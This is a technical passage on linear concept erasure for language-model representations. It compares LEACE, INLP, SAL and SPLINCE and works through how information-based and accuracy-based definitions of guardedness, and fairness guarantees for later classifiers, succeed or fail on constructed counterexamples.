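The same linear probes use a different loss from the paper's neural-network probe. They give both concept labels equal total weight in training, however rare one is, so the no-input baseline for a two-valued concept is always 1 bit. The neural-network probe has no such weighting, so its baseline is the ordinary entropy, which is 0.469 bits for a 90/10 split. On that split, a perfect probe would score 1 bit with the weighting and 0.469 bits without it.

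The amount of usable information depends on how often each label occurs. The earlier yes-or-no feature, which matches the label nine times in ten, provides 0.531 bits when the labels are equally common. On a test set with a 90/10 split, it provides only 0.211 bits, even if it is just as reliable for both labels, because there is less uncertainty about the label. An experimenter who measures on balanced data before erasure and on data with the natural 90/10 split afterwards could therefore report that a map removed 0.32 bits when it did nothing.

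### Guardedness in terms of accuracy

Most experiments report accuracy and not bits, and Ravfogel and colleagues first defined guarded vectors that way in *Null It Out*. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* restates that definition in the style of V-information. Write $A_V(Z\mid X)$ for the highest accuracy that any predictor in V reaches given X, and $A_V(Z)$ for the highest without it. Then

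$$I^A_V(X\to Z) = A_V(Z\mid X) - A_V(Z),$$

and h ε-guards X in terms of accuracy if $I^A_V(h(X)\to Z) < \varepsilon$. For a binary concept the gain lies between 0 and ½.

This version has a direct consequence for fairness. Suppose someone trains a linear classifier on the erased vectors for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to invite a person to an interview. The independence gap compares how its decisions Ŷ are distributed in the two concept groups:

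$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sum_{y}\big|\,P(\hat Y=y\mid Z=0) - P(\hat Y=y\mid Z=1)\,\big|.$$

With two possible decisions, both terms of the sum are equal, so the gap is twice the difference between the groups' yes-rates and can't exceed 2. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 4ε if the two groups are the same size and the vectors are ε-guarded in terms of accuracy against linear classifiers.

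The proof turns the decision classifier into a gender classifier. Say it answers yes for a share a of the men and a smaller share b of the women. Guess "man" whenever it answers yes and "woman" whenever it answers no. This is still a linear rule, and on balanced data its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-b) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b).$$

Guardedness means that no linear rule's accuracy exceeds ½ by ε or more, so a − b is below 2ε and the gap is below 4ε. If ε = 0.02, the yes-rates differ by less than four percentage points. The balance has to hold only overall, so women may still be a large majority among the nurses and a small minority among the surgeons.

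The result fails when the groups differ in size. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data, and the representation is a single feature that is "yes" for 90% of this group and 20% of the other. Always guessing the majority group is right 90% of the time, while guessing from the feature is right only 89% of the time, so the accuracy gain is zero. But a classifier that answers yes whenever the feature does will accept 90% of one group and 20% of the other, for a gap of 1.4. Usable information reveals the problem, at 0.163 bits for linear predictors. So does balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, which is 85%. The proof works for any group sizes if balanced accuracy replaces accuracy, since the factors of ½ are then part of the score.

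The bound is also hard to apply in practice because it concerns the best linear rule, which a trained probe need not be. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, recall that finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. People therefore train linear classifiers on a convex substitute such as log loss. After RLACE, the gender probes of Ravfogel and colleagues scored no more than 2% above the majority baseline on the biographies. These scores give only a lower limit on the best linear accuracy, so they don't provide the upper limit that the 4ε bound needs.

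### A perfect predictor with almost no confidence

Ravfogel and colleagues introduce the accuracy version because they think a limit on usable information doesn't directly limit accuracy. Their example is a log-linear model on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability of ½ + Δ. If Δ is 0.01, the model's log loss is 0.971 bits, barely below the 1 bit of a coin toss, even though all its predictions are correct.

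Guardedness depends on the best predictor in the family, but the example considers only one. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on every input has a score of 0.04 toward that label. If V is the family of all linear classifiers, it also contains the model with all weights and the bias multiplied by 100. That model has scores of 4, probabilities of 0.98 and a log loss of 0.026 bits. Larger multiples bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is the full bit and the vectors are far from guarded.

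The example works only if the family can't scale up its weights. The same paper includes one such family, the discretised log-linear models, which keep a linear classifier's decision but replace its probability with a fixed value, δ for the chosen label and 1 − δ for the other. With δ = 0.51, even a perfect predictor yields only 0.029 bits of usable information.

Even so, the two definitions don't conflict for this family. With δ above ½, a rule that is right with frequency a has a log loss of −a log₂ δ − (1 − a) log₂(1 − δ), which falls in a straight line as a rises. The most accurate rule therefore also has the lowest loss, with or without the representation, and subtracting gives

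$$I_{V^\delta}(X\to Z) = I^A_V(X\to Z)\cdot\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Usable information is the accuracy gain multiplied by a factor that depends on δ. Perfect prediction of a balanced label is worth 0.029 bits at δ = 0.51 and 3.3 bits at δ = 0.99. The second figure exceeds the label's entropy because the baseline is a constant guess made with 99% confidence, which is wrong half the time. A tolerance ε for this family therefore means little unless δ is also given.

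### Zero usable information at 95% accuracy

Accuracy and information can diverge much more than this, even when the weights are unrestricted. Let the representation be a single number x, and let classes A and B be equally common. In class A, x is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. In class B, x is always 0.

The average of A is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as the average of B, so a linear probe's score wx + b averages b in both classes. Because log loss is convex, it cannot fall below 1 bit, as with the four points (±1, ±1). Linear usable information is therefore zero, and x is linearly guarded.

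Now suppose a classifier labels everything below −0.5 as a member of A. It is right for 90% of A and all of B, or 95% overall, so the accuracy gain is 0.45 out of a possible 0.5. Used as a decision rule, the same threshold accepts 90% of A and nobody in B, which gives an independence gap of 1.8. This is exactly four times 0.45, so the factor of 4 in the bound can't be lowered.

One can see where the information goes by giving the threshold rule different amounts of confidence. Let its score for class A be −c(x + ½):

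| c | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 95% | 1.008 bits |
| 1 | 95% | 1.34 bits |
| 5 | 95% | 3.53 bits |

The members of A at +9 lie far on the wrong side of the threshold. At c = 5 each of them adds about 69 bits of loss, which outweighs everything gained on the other 95% of the data. Scaling up the weights helped the accurate predictor in the earlier example because that predictor made no mistakes, but here it increases the loss.

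The discretised family gives a different result on the same data. Its penalty for a mistake does not depend on how far the point is from the threshold, so at δ = 0.75 the number x provides 0.71 bits. For the log-linear family x provides no information, even though both families are "linear" in the sense that every decision boundary is a threshold on a linear score. This difference matters for the experiments in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. A theorem in that paper about later yes-or-no classifiers covers only the discretised family, but RLACE erases against ordinary log-linear models, so Ravfogel and colleagues discretise the models after training.

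A threshold can classify a guarded representation with more than 95% accuracy. Ben-David and colleagues give a construction that works for every convex loss. A share 1 − ν of the points lies close to zero, at +M for one class and −M for the other. The remaining share ν lies on the wrong side, at −1 for the first class and +1 for the second. A threshold at zero misclassifies only the share ν. If M = ν/(1 − ν), the class averages coincide and linear usable information is zero. With ν = 0.01, the representation is perfectly guarded, yet the threshold is 99% accurate. If M is smaller still, the classifier with the lowest convex loss has the wrong sign and misclassifies 99% of the data.

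It may seem odd that this is possible, because log loss has a well-known guarantee, called classification calibration, that minimising it also minimises errors. The guarantee assumes that the family contains the best predictor of all. Ben-David and colleagues stress that it says nothing when the family is restricted and the best predictor lies outside it, which is the normal situation for a linear probe. If V contains every predictor, a small amount of information does limit accuracy. On balanced data the accuracy gain g satisfies

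$$I(X;Z) \ge \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,g^2,$$

so 0.01 bits allow an accuracy of at most 55.9%. Linear predictors have no comparable limit even at zero bits.

Real representations may rarely look like these constructions. Equal averages and an accurate threshold can coexist only if a few points lie far enough out to balance many points near the threshold. Ben-David and colleagues obtain useful guarantees when an accurate threshold also has a wide margin relative to its share of errors. But some erasure methods equalise the class averages on purpose, so it is worth checking whether a threshold can still classify the erased vectors accurately.

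A standard audit is unlikely to catch the problem. Many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting half. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the classes are, so it avoids the trouble with label frequencies. In the example, the score −x ranks a member of A above a member of B with probability 0.9, so its AUROC is 0.9. As He and colleagues note, such scores can exist even when the averages are equal, but a fitted probe won't find them, because a linear probe trained to the optimum of a strictly convex loss outputs a constant on its own training data and gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

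The AUROC on new data would be erratic. In a finite sample, the share of A at +9 will be slightly below or above 10%, so the class averages will differ a little and the probe will learn a small non-zero weight. If the share is below 10%, the weight is negative and the AUROC is 0.9; if it is above, the AUROC is 0.1. Averaged over many training samples, the attacker could appear close to chance. When the representation is a single number, trying every threshold avoids this, but in hundreds of dimensions the equivalent search is the NP-hard problem again.

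### Equal average scores and equal decisions

*LEACE* lists several conditions equivalent to linear guardedness, including that every linear classifier exhibits "statistical parity" with respect to the concept. In the fairness literature, this phrase usually means that a classifier accepts the same share of each group, which is what the independence gap measures. On that reading, the claim would be false for x, because the vectors are linearly guarded but the threshold rule accepts 90% of A and none of B.

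The appendix that proves the equivalence uses a weaker definition. There, a function f has statistical parity if its average output is the same in every group:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] \quad\text{for all } z,$$

and f is the raw score b + Wx, before any threshold. The theorem is correct in this sense. For the score −x − ½, the average is −½ in A and −½ in B. In class A, however, it is an average of many small positive scores and a few very negative ones, and the threshold discards exactly the difference in size that made them balance. Turning the scores into probabilities upsets the balance too. The average probability of class A that this score implies is 0.56 for members of A and 0.38 for members of B.

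So linear guardedness gives equal average scores, but most decisions people care about aren't averages of scores. *Null It Out* argues that a final linear layer that sees only linearly guarded vectors can't use the protected attribute. For a yes-or-no decision on balanced data, that paper's accuracy-based definition supports this conclusion, since a gain of zero implies a gap of zero. The information-based definition doesn't support it even in that case. With more than two possible decisions, neither definition is enough, because the predicted classes can jointly reveal the concept.

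## Linear guardedness: what it requires and the smallest edit that achieves it

In the constructed examples so far, linear probes gained nothing under log loss whenever the classes had the same average vector. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are exactly what linear guardedness requires. Suppose X has a finite mean and every label of Z has a non-zero probability. Then these four statements are equivalent:

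- X linearly guards Z.
- Under every convex loss, no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor.
- Every class has the same mean vector, so E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every label z.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label indicator, a variable that is 1 for examples with that label and 0 for the rest.

The argument about the worst possible representation already connects the first two. The last two are the same condition in different notation. Write μ for the overall mean, $\mu_z$ for the mean of class z, $p_z$ for its share of the data and $1_z$ for its indicator. Then

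$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,1_z) = \mathbb{E}[X\,1_z] - p_z\,\mu = p_z(\mu_z-\mu),$$

which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. It remains to connect the means to the losses.

### Equal means and zero gain

Suppose all class means equal μ. Take any linear predictor f(x) = b + Wx and any loss L that is convex in the prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Within class z this gives

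$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X),z)\mid Z=z\big] \ge L(b+W\mu_z,\,z) = L(b+W\mu,\,z).$$

Averaged over the classes, the loss of f is at least that of a predictor that always outputs b + Wμ. That predictor is constant, so f can't beat the best constant predictor.

For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under log loss. The best constant gives each label its true share $p_z$, and a linear classifier can do this with all its weights at zero. Now consider a small change in the weight vector $w_z$ that produces the score for label z. With a softmax output, the derivative of the log loss (in nats) with respect to that score is the predicted probability of z minus the indicator of z. The derivative with respect to $w_z$ is therefore

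$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_z-1_z)X\big] = p_z(\mu-\mu_z).$$

If this derivative were not zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the loss, and the constant would not be the best predictor. Hence $\mu_z=\mu$ for every label $z$. The derivative also equals the negative of the covariance between $X$ and the indicator of $z$, so if any of these covariances is non-zero, a probe can improve on the constant by moving along it.

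This second argument works for log loss but not for some other convex losses. Support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − zs), where s is the score and the label z is +1 or −1. Take the earlier feature that is "yes" for 90% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the data, and for 20% of everyone else. If the larger group is labelled +1, a constant score of 1 gives an average loss of 0.2, and using the feature cannot lower it, even though the class means are 0.9 and 0.2. So on unbalanced data, a support vector machine's failure to beat a constant score is not evidence that the class means are equal. The proof in *LEACE* excludes such cases by requiring that the loss always change when the score of a wrong label changes.

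Small differences between the class means leave little linearly usable information. For a binary concept, expanding the log loss around the best constant prediction shows that this information is roughly R²/2 nats, where R² is the share of the label's variance that a linear regression on X explains. If two equally common classes have means 0.2 standard deviations apart, R² is about 0.01 and the linearly usable information is about 0.007 bits. This representation is 0.01-guarded in bits, but it is not linearly guarded.

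### What an affine eraser must do

An affine eraser has the form h(x) = Px + a, with a matrix P and a constant vector a. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the cross-covariance matrix, whose columns are the covariances of X with the label indicators. Since constants don't affect covariance,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h(X),Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

The erased vectors are linearly guarded exactly when P sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. For a concept with two labels, all the columns are multiples of a single vector, the difference between the class means. For k labels, they span at most k − 1 dimensions, because the label indicators always sum to 1.

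Several older methods meet this condition, although their inventors had not proved that it guarantees linear guardedness. Mean projection removes the component of each vector along the difference between two class means. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) removes components along the leading singular vectors of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and it meets the condition if the number of components removed equals the rank of that matrix. The two methods are identical for a two-valued concept. *LEACE* also includes fair PCA, which is principal component analysis with a fairness constraint, among the methods that meet the condition with suitable settings.

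INLP deletes the direction of a classifier's weights, which generally differs from the direction of the difference between the class means, so the means can still be unequal after a deletion.

### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. LEACE chooses the affine map with the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert h(X)-X\rVert^2$.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of X, and suppose that it is invertible. (If it isn't, a pseudoinverse does the same job.) The derivation starts by whitening the representation:

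$$U = \Sigma^{-1/2}(X-\mu).$$

The coordinates of U are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the mean squared difference between two combinations $a^\top U$ and $d^\top U$ is simply $\lVert a-d\rVert^2$. Each centred coordinate of X is such a combination, $X_i-\mu_i=a_i^\top U$, where $a_i$ is the i-th row of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The eraser has to replace it with a combination $d_i^\top U$ that doesn't covary with Z, so $d_i$ must be orthogonal to the columns of $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$. The nearest such vector to $a_i$ is $(I-\Pi)a_i$, where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space that those columns span. Putting the coordinates back together gives the LEACE formula:

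$$h(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

LEACE whitens the centred vector, projects it onto the directions that covary with the concept, unwhitens the result and subtracts that from the original vector. Each coordinate gets its own best replacement, so the map remains optimal even if some coordinates matter more than others. *LEACE* proves that this map minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product.

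For a two-valued concept the formula becomes easier to interpret. Let c be the covariance of X with the label and let $w=\Sigma^{-1}c$, which is, up to scale, the weight vector of a least-squares probe for the concept. Then

$$h(x) = x - \frac{w^\top(x-\mu)}{w^\top c}\,c.$$

LEACE moves each vector along the difference between the class means, by an amount that depends on the probe's score. Mean projection uses the class-mean direction c for both the direction and the amount, and INLP with a least-squares probe uses the probe direction w for both. On the BERT biographies, removing one direction with LEACE was enough to reduce linear gender prediction to chance.

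### A case with two coordinates

Let x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and let the concept covary only with x₁. Then c is proportional to (1, 0) and w to (1, −0.6). The formula subtracts x₁ − 0.6x₂ from the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, so

$$h(x_1,x_2) = (0.6\,x_2,\; x_2).$$

The mean squared change is the variance of x₁ − 0.6x₂, which is 1 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64. LEACE can keep 0.6x₂ in the first coordinate because x₂ doesn't covary with the concept.

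| Method | Edited vector | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (0.6x₂, x₂) | 0.64 |
| Mean projection or SAL | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| INLP with least-squares probes | (0, 0) | 2 |

INLP first deletes the direction (1, −0.6). What remains lies along (0.6, 1) and still covaries with the concept, so INLP deletes that too.

LEACE is generally an oblique projection, meaning that it moves vectors onto a subspace in a direction that isn't perpendicular to that subspace. This can make individual vectors longer. Here it sends (0, 10) to (6, 10). In early experiments that applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, this lengthening made the vectors at some layers grow without limit.

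The size of the edit doesn't depend on how strongly the concept covaries with the representation. In the example, it is 0.64 whether the covariance between x₁ and the label is 0.5 or 0.001, because the condition requires a covariance of exactly zero and the map can't use a vector's label when editing it.

If the label is available, a much smaller edit is possible. *LEACE* derives an "oracle" version that replaces x with $x-\mu_z+\mu$, which moves each class mean onto the overall mean. If the two classes are equally common and their means for x₁ are ±0.5, the mean squared change is 0.25. If the means are ±0.001, it is one millionth. However, this version needs the concept label for every vector, including new ones.

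Requiring exactly zero covariance can even delete the whole representation. LEACE also works for numerical concepts if squared error is the only loss. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second vector as the concept, in a case where the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is invertible. Then $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ forces $P=0$, even though the covariances are small. A small positive tolerance would allow much less destructive edits, but linear guardedness does not allow one.

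### Keeping the covariance with the task

The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ fixes which directions P must send to zero, a set called its kernel. It doesn't fix where the remaining vectors land, which is the range of P. LEACE chooses the range that minimises the mean squared change, without considering the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint that preserves the covariance with the task label Y:

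$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}.$$

Their method, SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), makes the smallest edit that satisfies both constraints. The second preserves the covariance as a vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the vector's length would generally be a weaker requirement.

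Suppose that in the two-coordinate case the task label covaries equally with x₁ and x₂. LEACE changes the direction of this covariance from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1). SPLINCE keeps it at (1, 1) by replacing x₁ with x₂, a mean squared change of 0.8.

The edit must be much larger if the task and the concept covary with nearly the same direction. If the task covariance is proportional to (1, 0.1), SPLINCE has to replace x₁ with 10x₂, and the mean squared change is 89. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear map that preserves one direction and removes the other must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. That factor is about 10 in this example. If the directions coincide, no linear map can do both.

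The effect on real vectors can also be large. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors in a subset of the biographies where 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the profession label and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLINCE keeps all of it by construction.

However, this may make no difference to a new classifier. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, linear models retrained on their outputs make identical predictions, provided that training has a unique optimum and no regularisation (no penalty on the weights). If one projection maps two vectors to the same edited vector, so does the other. An invertible linear map therefore converts either set of edited vectors into the other, and the new classifier's weights can absorb that map. In the two-coordinate case, LEACE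 gives (0.6x₂, x₂), mean projection gives (0, x₂) and SPLINCE gives (x₂, x₂). In all three cases, the linear functions of the edited vector are exactly the multiples of x₂.

LEACE, full-rank SAL and SPLINCE leave unrestricted linear predictors with exactly the same usable information about Y. LEACE, the smallest edit, is therefore no better for a retrained linear classifier than the other two, and a large loss of covariance with the task doesn't imply a loss of usable information about it.

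The range matters when a penalty limits the weights, because some edited vectors need larger weights than others to produce the same predictions. In the experiment with professors, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy when Holstege and colleagues chose the penalty on validation data, but the advantage disappeared as they weakened the penalty. With all 28 occupations, the association with gender is weaker, and all three methods had accuracies between 81.5% and 81.6% after retraining, even with a penalty.

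The range also matters if nobody retrains the classifier. With the original final layer, accuracy on the 28 occupations was 78.4% after SAL and 81.1% after both LEACE and SPLINCE.

Retraining is often impractical for a large language model, so Holstege and colleagues also edited the last layer of several Llama models without retraining them. They gave the models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for gender stereotype, which is high for "plumber", and one for factual gender, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The goal was to erase the first and preserve the second. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" in Llama 2 7B:

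| Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

All three edits nearly remove the effect of the stereotype, but SPLINCE increases the effect of factual gender well beyond its original level, so preserving a covariance doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge having no theory of when the extra constraint helps, and SPLINCE did worse on a pronoun-resolution test as they applied it to more layers. Another approach to the same problem, by He and colleagues, requires equal concept means only among examples with the same task label.

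### Why the number of deleted directions is not a dimension

INLP needed about a hundred directions to hide gender from linear probes, while LEACE needs one. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove that the larger number is not a valid measure of how widely the network spreads the concept.

Their construction uses two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The concept is the sign of S, and the representation is

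$$X_a = (S+aN,\; N)$$

for some fixed number a. Whatever a is, subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first gives back S, so every version contains the same information and a single linear direction is enough to predict the concept. The best linear probe makes the same predictions for every a.

By contrast, an iterative eraser with least-squares probes stops after one step if a = 0 and after two steps otherwise. If a = 0, the first probe's weights point along (1, 0), and deleting this direction leaves only N. If a is nonzero, the weights are proportional to (1, −a). The remaining direction, (a, 1), carries aS + (1 + a²)N, which still covaries with the concept, so the eraser deletes it too. With a = 1, a linear regression on what remains after the first step still explains about 13% of the label's variance.

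LEACE takes only one step, whatever the value of a, because the covariance of $X_a$ with the label always points along (1, 0). Its output is (aN, N), which is independent of the concept. Applying an invertible linear map before LEACE gives the same result as applying it afterwards, because the whitening adjusts to the new coordinates. Jin and colleagues similarly prove that the number of steps an iterative eraser takes doesn't depend on the coordinates if its measure of length, its probe and any penalty all transform along with them. Ordinary Euclidean projection keeps its measure of length fixed, so the number of steps can change.

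The gap can be much larger than one step. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept that needs two directions, a Euclidean eraser took two steps in the original coordinates. It stopped only once it had deleted all eight dimensions after each of 200 random linear maps that stretched some directions at least three times as much as others. An eraser that measured length with the covariance matrix took two steps every time.

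A practical stopping rule can miss a small effect. With 4,000 examples, a trained probe and a minimum score for continuing, the eraser stopped after one step in all 20 runs for both a = 0 and a = 0.25. It took at least two steps for every tested value of a from 0.5 to 2.

Jin and colleagues also transformed vectors from V-JEPA2, a video model. The concept to be erased was whether a hand in the picture touches an object. Before erasure, attackers had an average AUROC of 0.822 with or without the transformation. After ten deletions, new attackers reached 0.665 on the original vectors and 0.776 on the transformed ones. The experiment used only five transformations and one model, and it is mainly an illustration, since the theorem doesn't depend on it.

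Sampling error can also make a concept appear to have more directions than it does. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors with 1,024 coordinates in which only the first determined the concept. After mean projection fitted to 100 examples, an attacker trained on separate data still had an AUROC of 0.881. Fitting the projection to 8,000 examples reduced this to 0.572. The projection had removed a poor estimate of the right direction, and an experimenter could mistake the remaining signal for a second direction.

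A hundred deletions do not imply that the concept has a hundred dimensions. The count still describes what a particular procedure did in the network's own coordinates, and those coordinates may matter for other reasons.

### What linear usable information does not register

An invertible linear map doesn't change how much information an unrestricted linear family can use, so linear usable information is the same for all versions of $X_a$, even though Euclidean erasers treat them differently.

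Reducing linear usable information to zero makes the class means equal, but the class distributions can still differ in other ways. If two classes have covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₀, an affine eraser with linear part $P$ turns them into $P\Sigma_1P^\top$ and $P\Sigma_0P^\top$, which generally still differ. For example, suppose the data are the four points (±1, ±1) and the concept is whether the signs agree. The class means are already equal, so $\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ and Π = 0. LEACE therefore returns every vector unchanged, and a probe that can multiply the coordinates can still recover the full bit of information about the concept.

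## What a guarantee against one family implies for other predictors

A guarantee against one predictor family does not always protect against another, as the four points (±1, ±1) show. Theory alone is enough to identify the cases where it does.

### Larger and smaller families

Let U be a predictor family that contains all of V, and suppose that both families contain the same constant predictors. Their entropies without the representation are then equal, so the larger family has at least as much usable information:

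$$I_V(h(X)\to Z) \le I_U(h(X)\to Z).$$

A map that ε-guards the representation over U therefore ε-guards it over V. For example, a guarantee against neural networks with one hidden layer covers linear classifiers, since two hidden units can reproduce any linear score s as max(0, s) − max(0, −s). A guarantee against linear classifiers does not cover these networks, since such a network can classify the four points even though a linear probe gains nothing from them.

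Without the condition about constant predictors, usable information can fall as the family grows, even to zero. Suppose 90% of the examples have label 1, and a feature is "no" for 30% of the examples with label 0 and "yes" for all others. V contains two constant predictors, which give label 1 a probability of 0.5 and 0.99, and a third predictor that gives it 0.99 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". The better constant has a log loss of 0.677 bits and the third predictor has 0.508, so the feature provides 0.169 bits of usable information. Adding the constant 0.9 to V gives a larger family, U. The new constant has a log loss of 0.469 bits, the lowest in U, so the usable information is zero. The feature is completely guarded over U but not over its subset V. Ordinary probes with a bias term avoid this problem.

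Many families overlap without one containing the other, such as linear classifiers and shallow decision trees. A guarantee then carries over only as far as one family can imitate the other. Suppose V and W share their constants, and for every predictor in W there is one in V whose expected log loss on the erased vectors is at most η higher. Then

$$I_W(h(X)\to Z) \le I_V(h(X)\to Z) + \eta.$$

However, η depends on the erased vectors. An eraser is fitted against V to produce vectors on which V predicts badly, and V may also imitate W badly on those vectors.

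### When a later classifier can't reveal the concept

Erased vectors usually go to a classifier for another task. Let t be this classifier and Ŷ = t(h(X)) its decision, for example a predicted occupation. An observer, meaning a predictor that sees only Ŷ, may try to infer Z, for example the person's gender.

If h(X) has no mutual information with gender, the data-processing inequality rules this out. For a restricted family the earlier condition applies: processing followed by prediction must itself be a prediction that the family can make. Because a decision is a different kind of input from a vector, stating this precisely takes two families: V for predictors that see h(X), and W for observers. Suppose they share their constants and that, for every g in W, the composition g∘t is in V. Whatever an observer predicts from Ŷ, some member of V can then predict from h(X), so $H_V(Z\mid h(X))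 \le H_W(Z\mid \hat Y)$ and

$$I_W(\hat Y\to Z) \le I_V(h(X)\to Z).$$

If h ε-guards the representation over V, the decision is also ε-guarded over W. Whether a guarantee still holds after a later classifier is applied therefore depends on this composition condition.

If h(X) is linearly guarded and t outputs the raw scores of a linear classifier, those scores are linearly guarded too, because a linear observer of the scores computes a linear function of h(X), which is already in V. Picking the label with the highest score is not a linear operation, so the classifier's decisions need a separate argument.

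### One yes-or-no decision

Ravfogel and colleagues prove a guarantee for binary concepts and binary decisions, using the family of discretised log-linear models that give the chosen label a fixed probability δ. If a map ε-guards the representation against this family, then observers from the same family can extract less than ε of usable information about the concept from the decision of any binary linear classifier.

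The proof shows that the composition condition holds. An observer of a single yes-or-no decision has only four rules: always guess the first label, always guess the second, copy the decision, or reverse it. Each is also a linear rule on the erased vectors. Zero weights and a suitable bias give the constant guesses, the classifier's own weights and bias copy its decision, and flipping the signs of both reverses it. The proof assumes that no vector lies exactly on the decision boundary. Since the observer's rule and the linear rule attach the same probability, δ, to each answer, the composition belongs to the same family.

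Ordinary log-linear models do not satisfy the condition. For instance, an observer may assign a probability of 0.6 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no". To match this, a model that takes h(X) as input would need a probability that jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at the boundary between "no" and "yes", but a log-linear model's probability changes gradually with the score.

The guarantee for binary decisions is false for ordinary log-linear models, not just unproven. The linearly guarded number x from earlier is a counterexample. A threshold at −0.5 accepts 90% of class A and none of class B, and that decision provides 0.758 bits of information about the class to a log-linear model. The discretised theorem still holds, because x isn't guarded against discretised models.

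The discretised guarantee may not hold for an observer that can choose its own probabilities. In the earlier case where one group made up nine tenths of the data, the yes-or-no feature was no better than always guessing that group, so discretised models gain nothing from it. But if a classifier's decision is this feature, an observer that can choose its own probabilities still gains 0.163 bits. This can't happen on balanced data, where zero discretised information makes the decision independent of the concept.

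The theorem also covers only one decision at a time. For the four points, the signs of x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the concept, but together they determine it. Two binary classifiers that are harmless separately can therefore reveal the concept to an observer who sees both decisions about the same person.

### Four quadrants and four labels

A single classifier with four labels can combine two such decisions. In the counterexample of Ravfogel and colleagues, the data form one cluster in each quadrant of the plane. The concept Z has one value in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants and the other value in the remaining two. If the clusters are equally large and their averages are (±1, ±1), both classes have the mean (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded. If the upper-right cluster instead held 40% of the data and the lower-left one 10%, their class would have the mean (0.6, 0.6),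 and a linear probe could use the difference between the class means to predict Z.

Now give a softmax classifier one label per quadrant, with these weight vectors for some positive α:

$$\theta_1=\alpha(1,1),\quad \theta_2=\alpha(-1,1),\quad \theta_3=\alpha(-1,-1),\quad \theta_4=\alpha(1,-1).$$

At the point (1, 1), the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier picks label 1. It picks label 1 throughout the upper-right quadrant, because α(x₁ + x₂) is the largest score there. By symmetry, the classifier assigns every point to the correct quadrant.

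The observer receives this label as four indicators, one equal to 1 and the rest 0. It gives labels 1 and 3 the weight c and labels 2 and 4 the weight −c, which separates the two values of the concept perfectly. Its log loss, log₂(1 + e⁻ᶜ), tends to zero as c grows, so a linear probe can extract 1 bit from the label, compared with 0 bits from the vectors.

The composition condition fails because an observer can group the labels in any way. Grouping labels 1 and 3 selects two opposite quadrants, which no single line can separate from the other two. With two labels, the only way to group them is one against the other, and each label corresponds to one side of a line.

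What the observer receives makes all the difference:

| Output of the four-label classifier | Linearly usable information about Z |
|---|---|
| Four raw scores | 0 bits |
| Four softmax probabilities | 1 bit |
| Predicted label, as four indicators | 1 bit |

For the probabilities, take the four points (±1, ±1) themselves. At α = 1, labels 1 and 3 have a combined probability of 0.79 when Z has one value and 0.21 when it has the other, so a linear predictor given these probabilities can tell the two values of Z apart. *LEACE* acknowledges in a footnote that another classifier on top of the softmax probabilities can recover an erased concept, and that the combination isn't linear. That is correct, but the guarantee is still of little help to anyone who erased the concept to control the classifier's output.

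For the four points, a classifier with three labels is enough to reveal the concept, so the protection doesn't extend beyond two labels. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 for one value of the concept and 0 for the other. A classifier with the scores x₁ + x₂, −(x₁ + x₂) and a constant 1 therefore picks the third label exactly when the coordinates have opposite signs.

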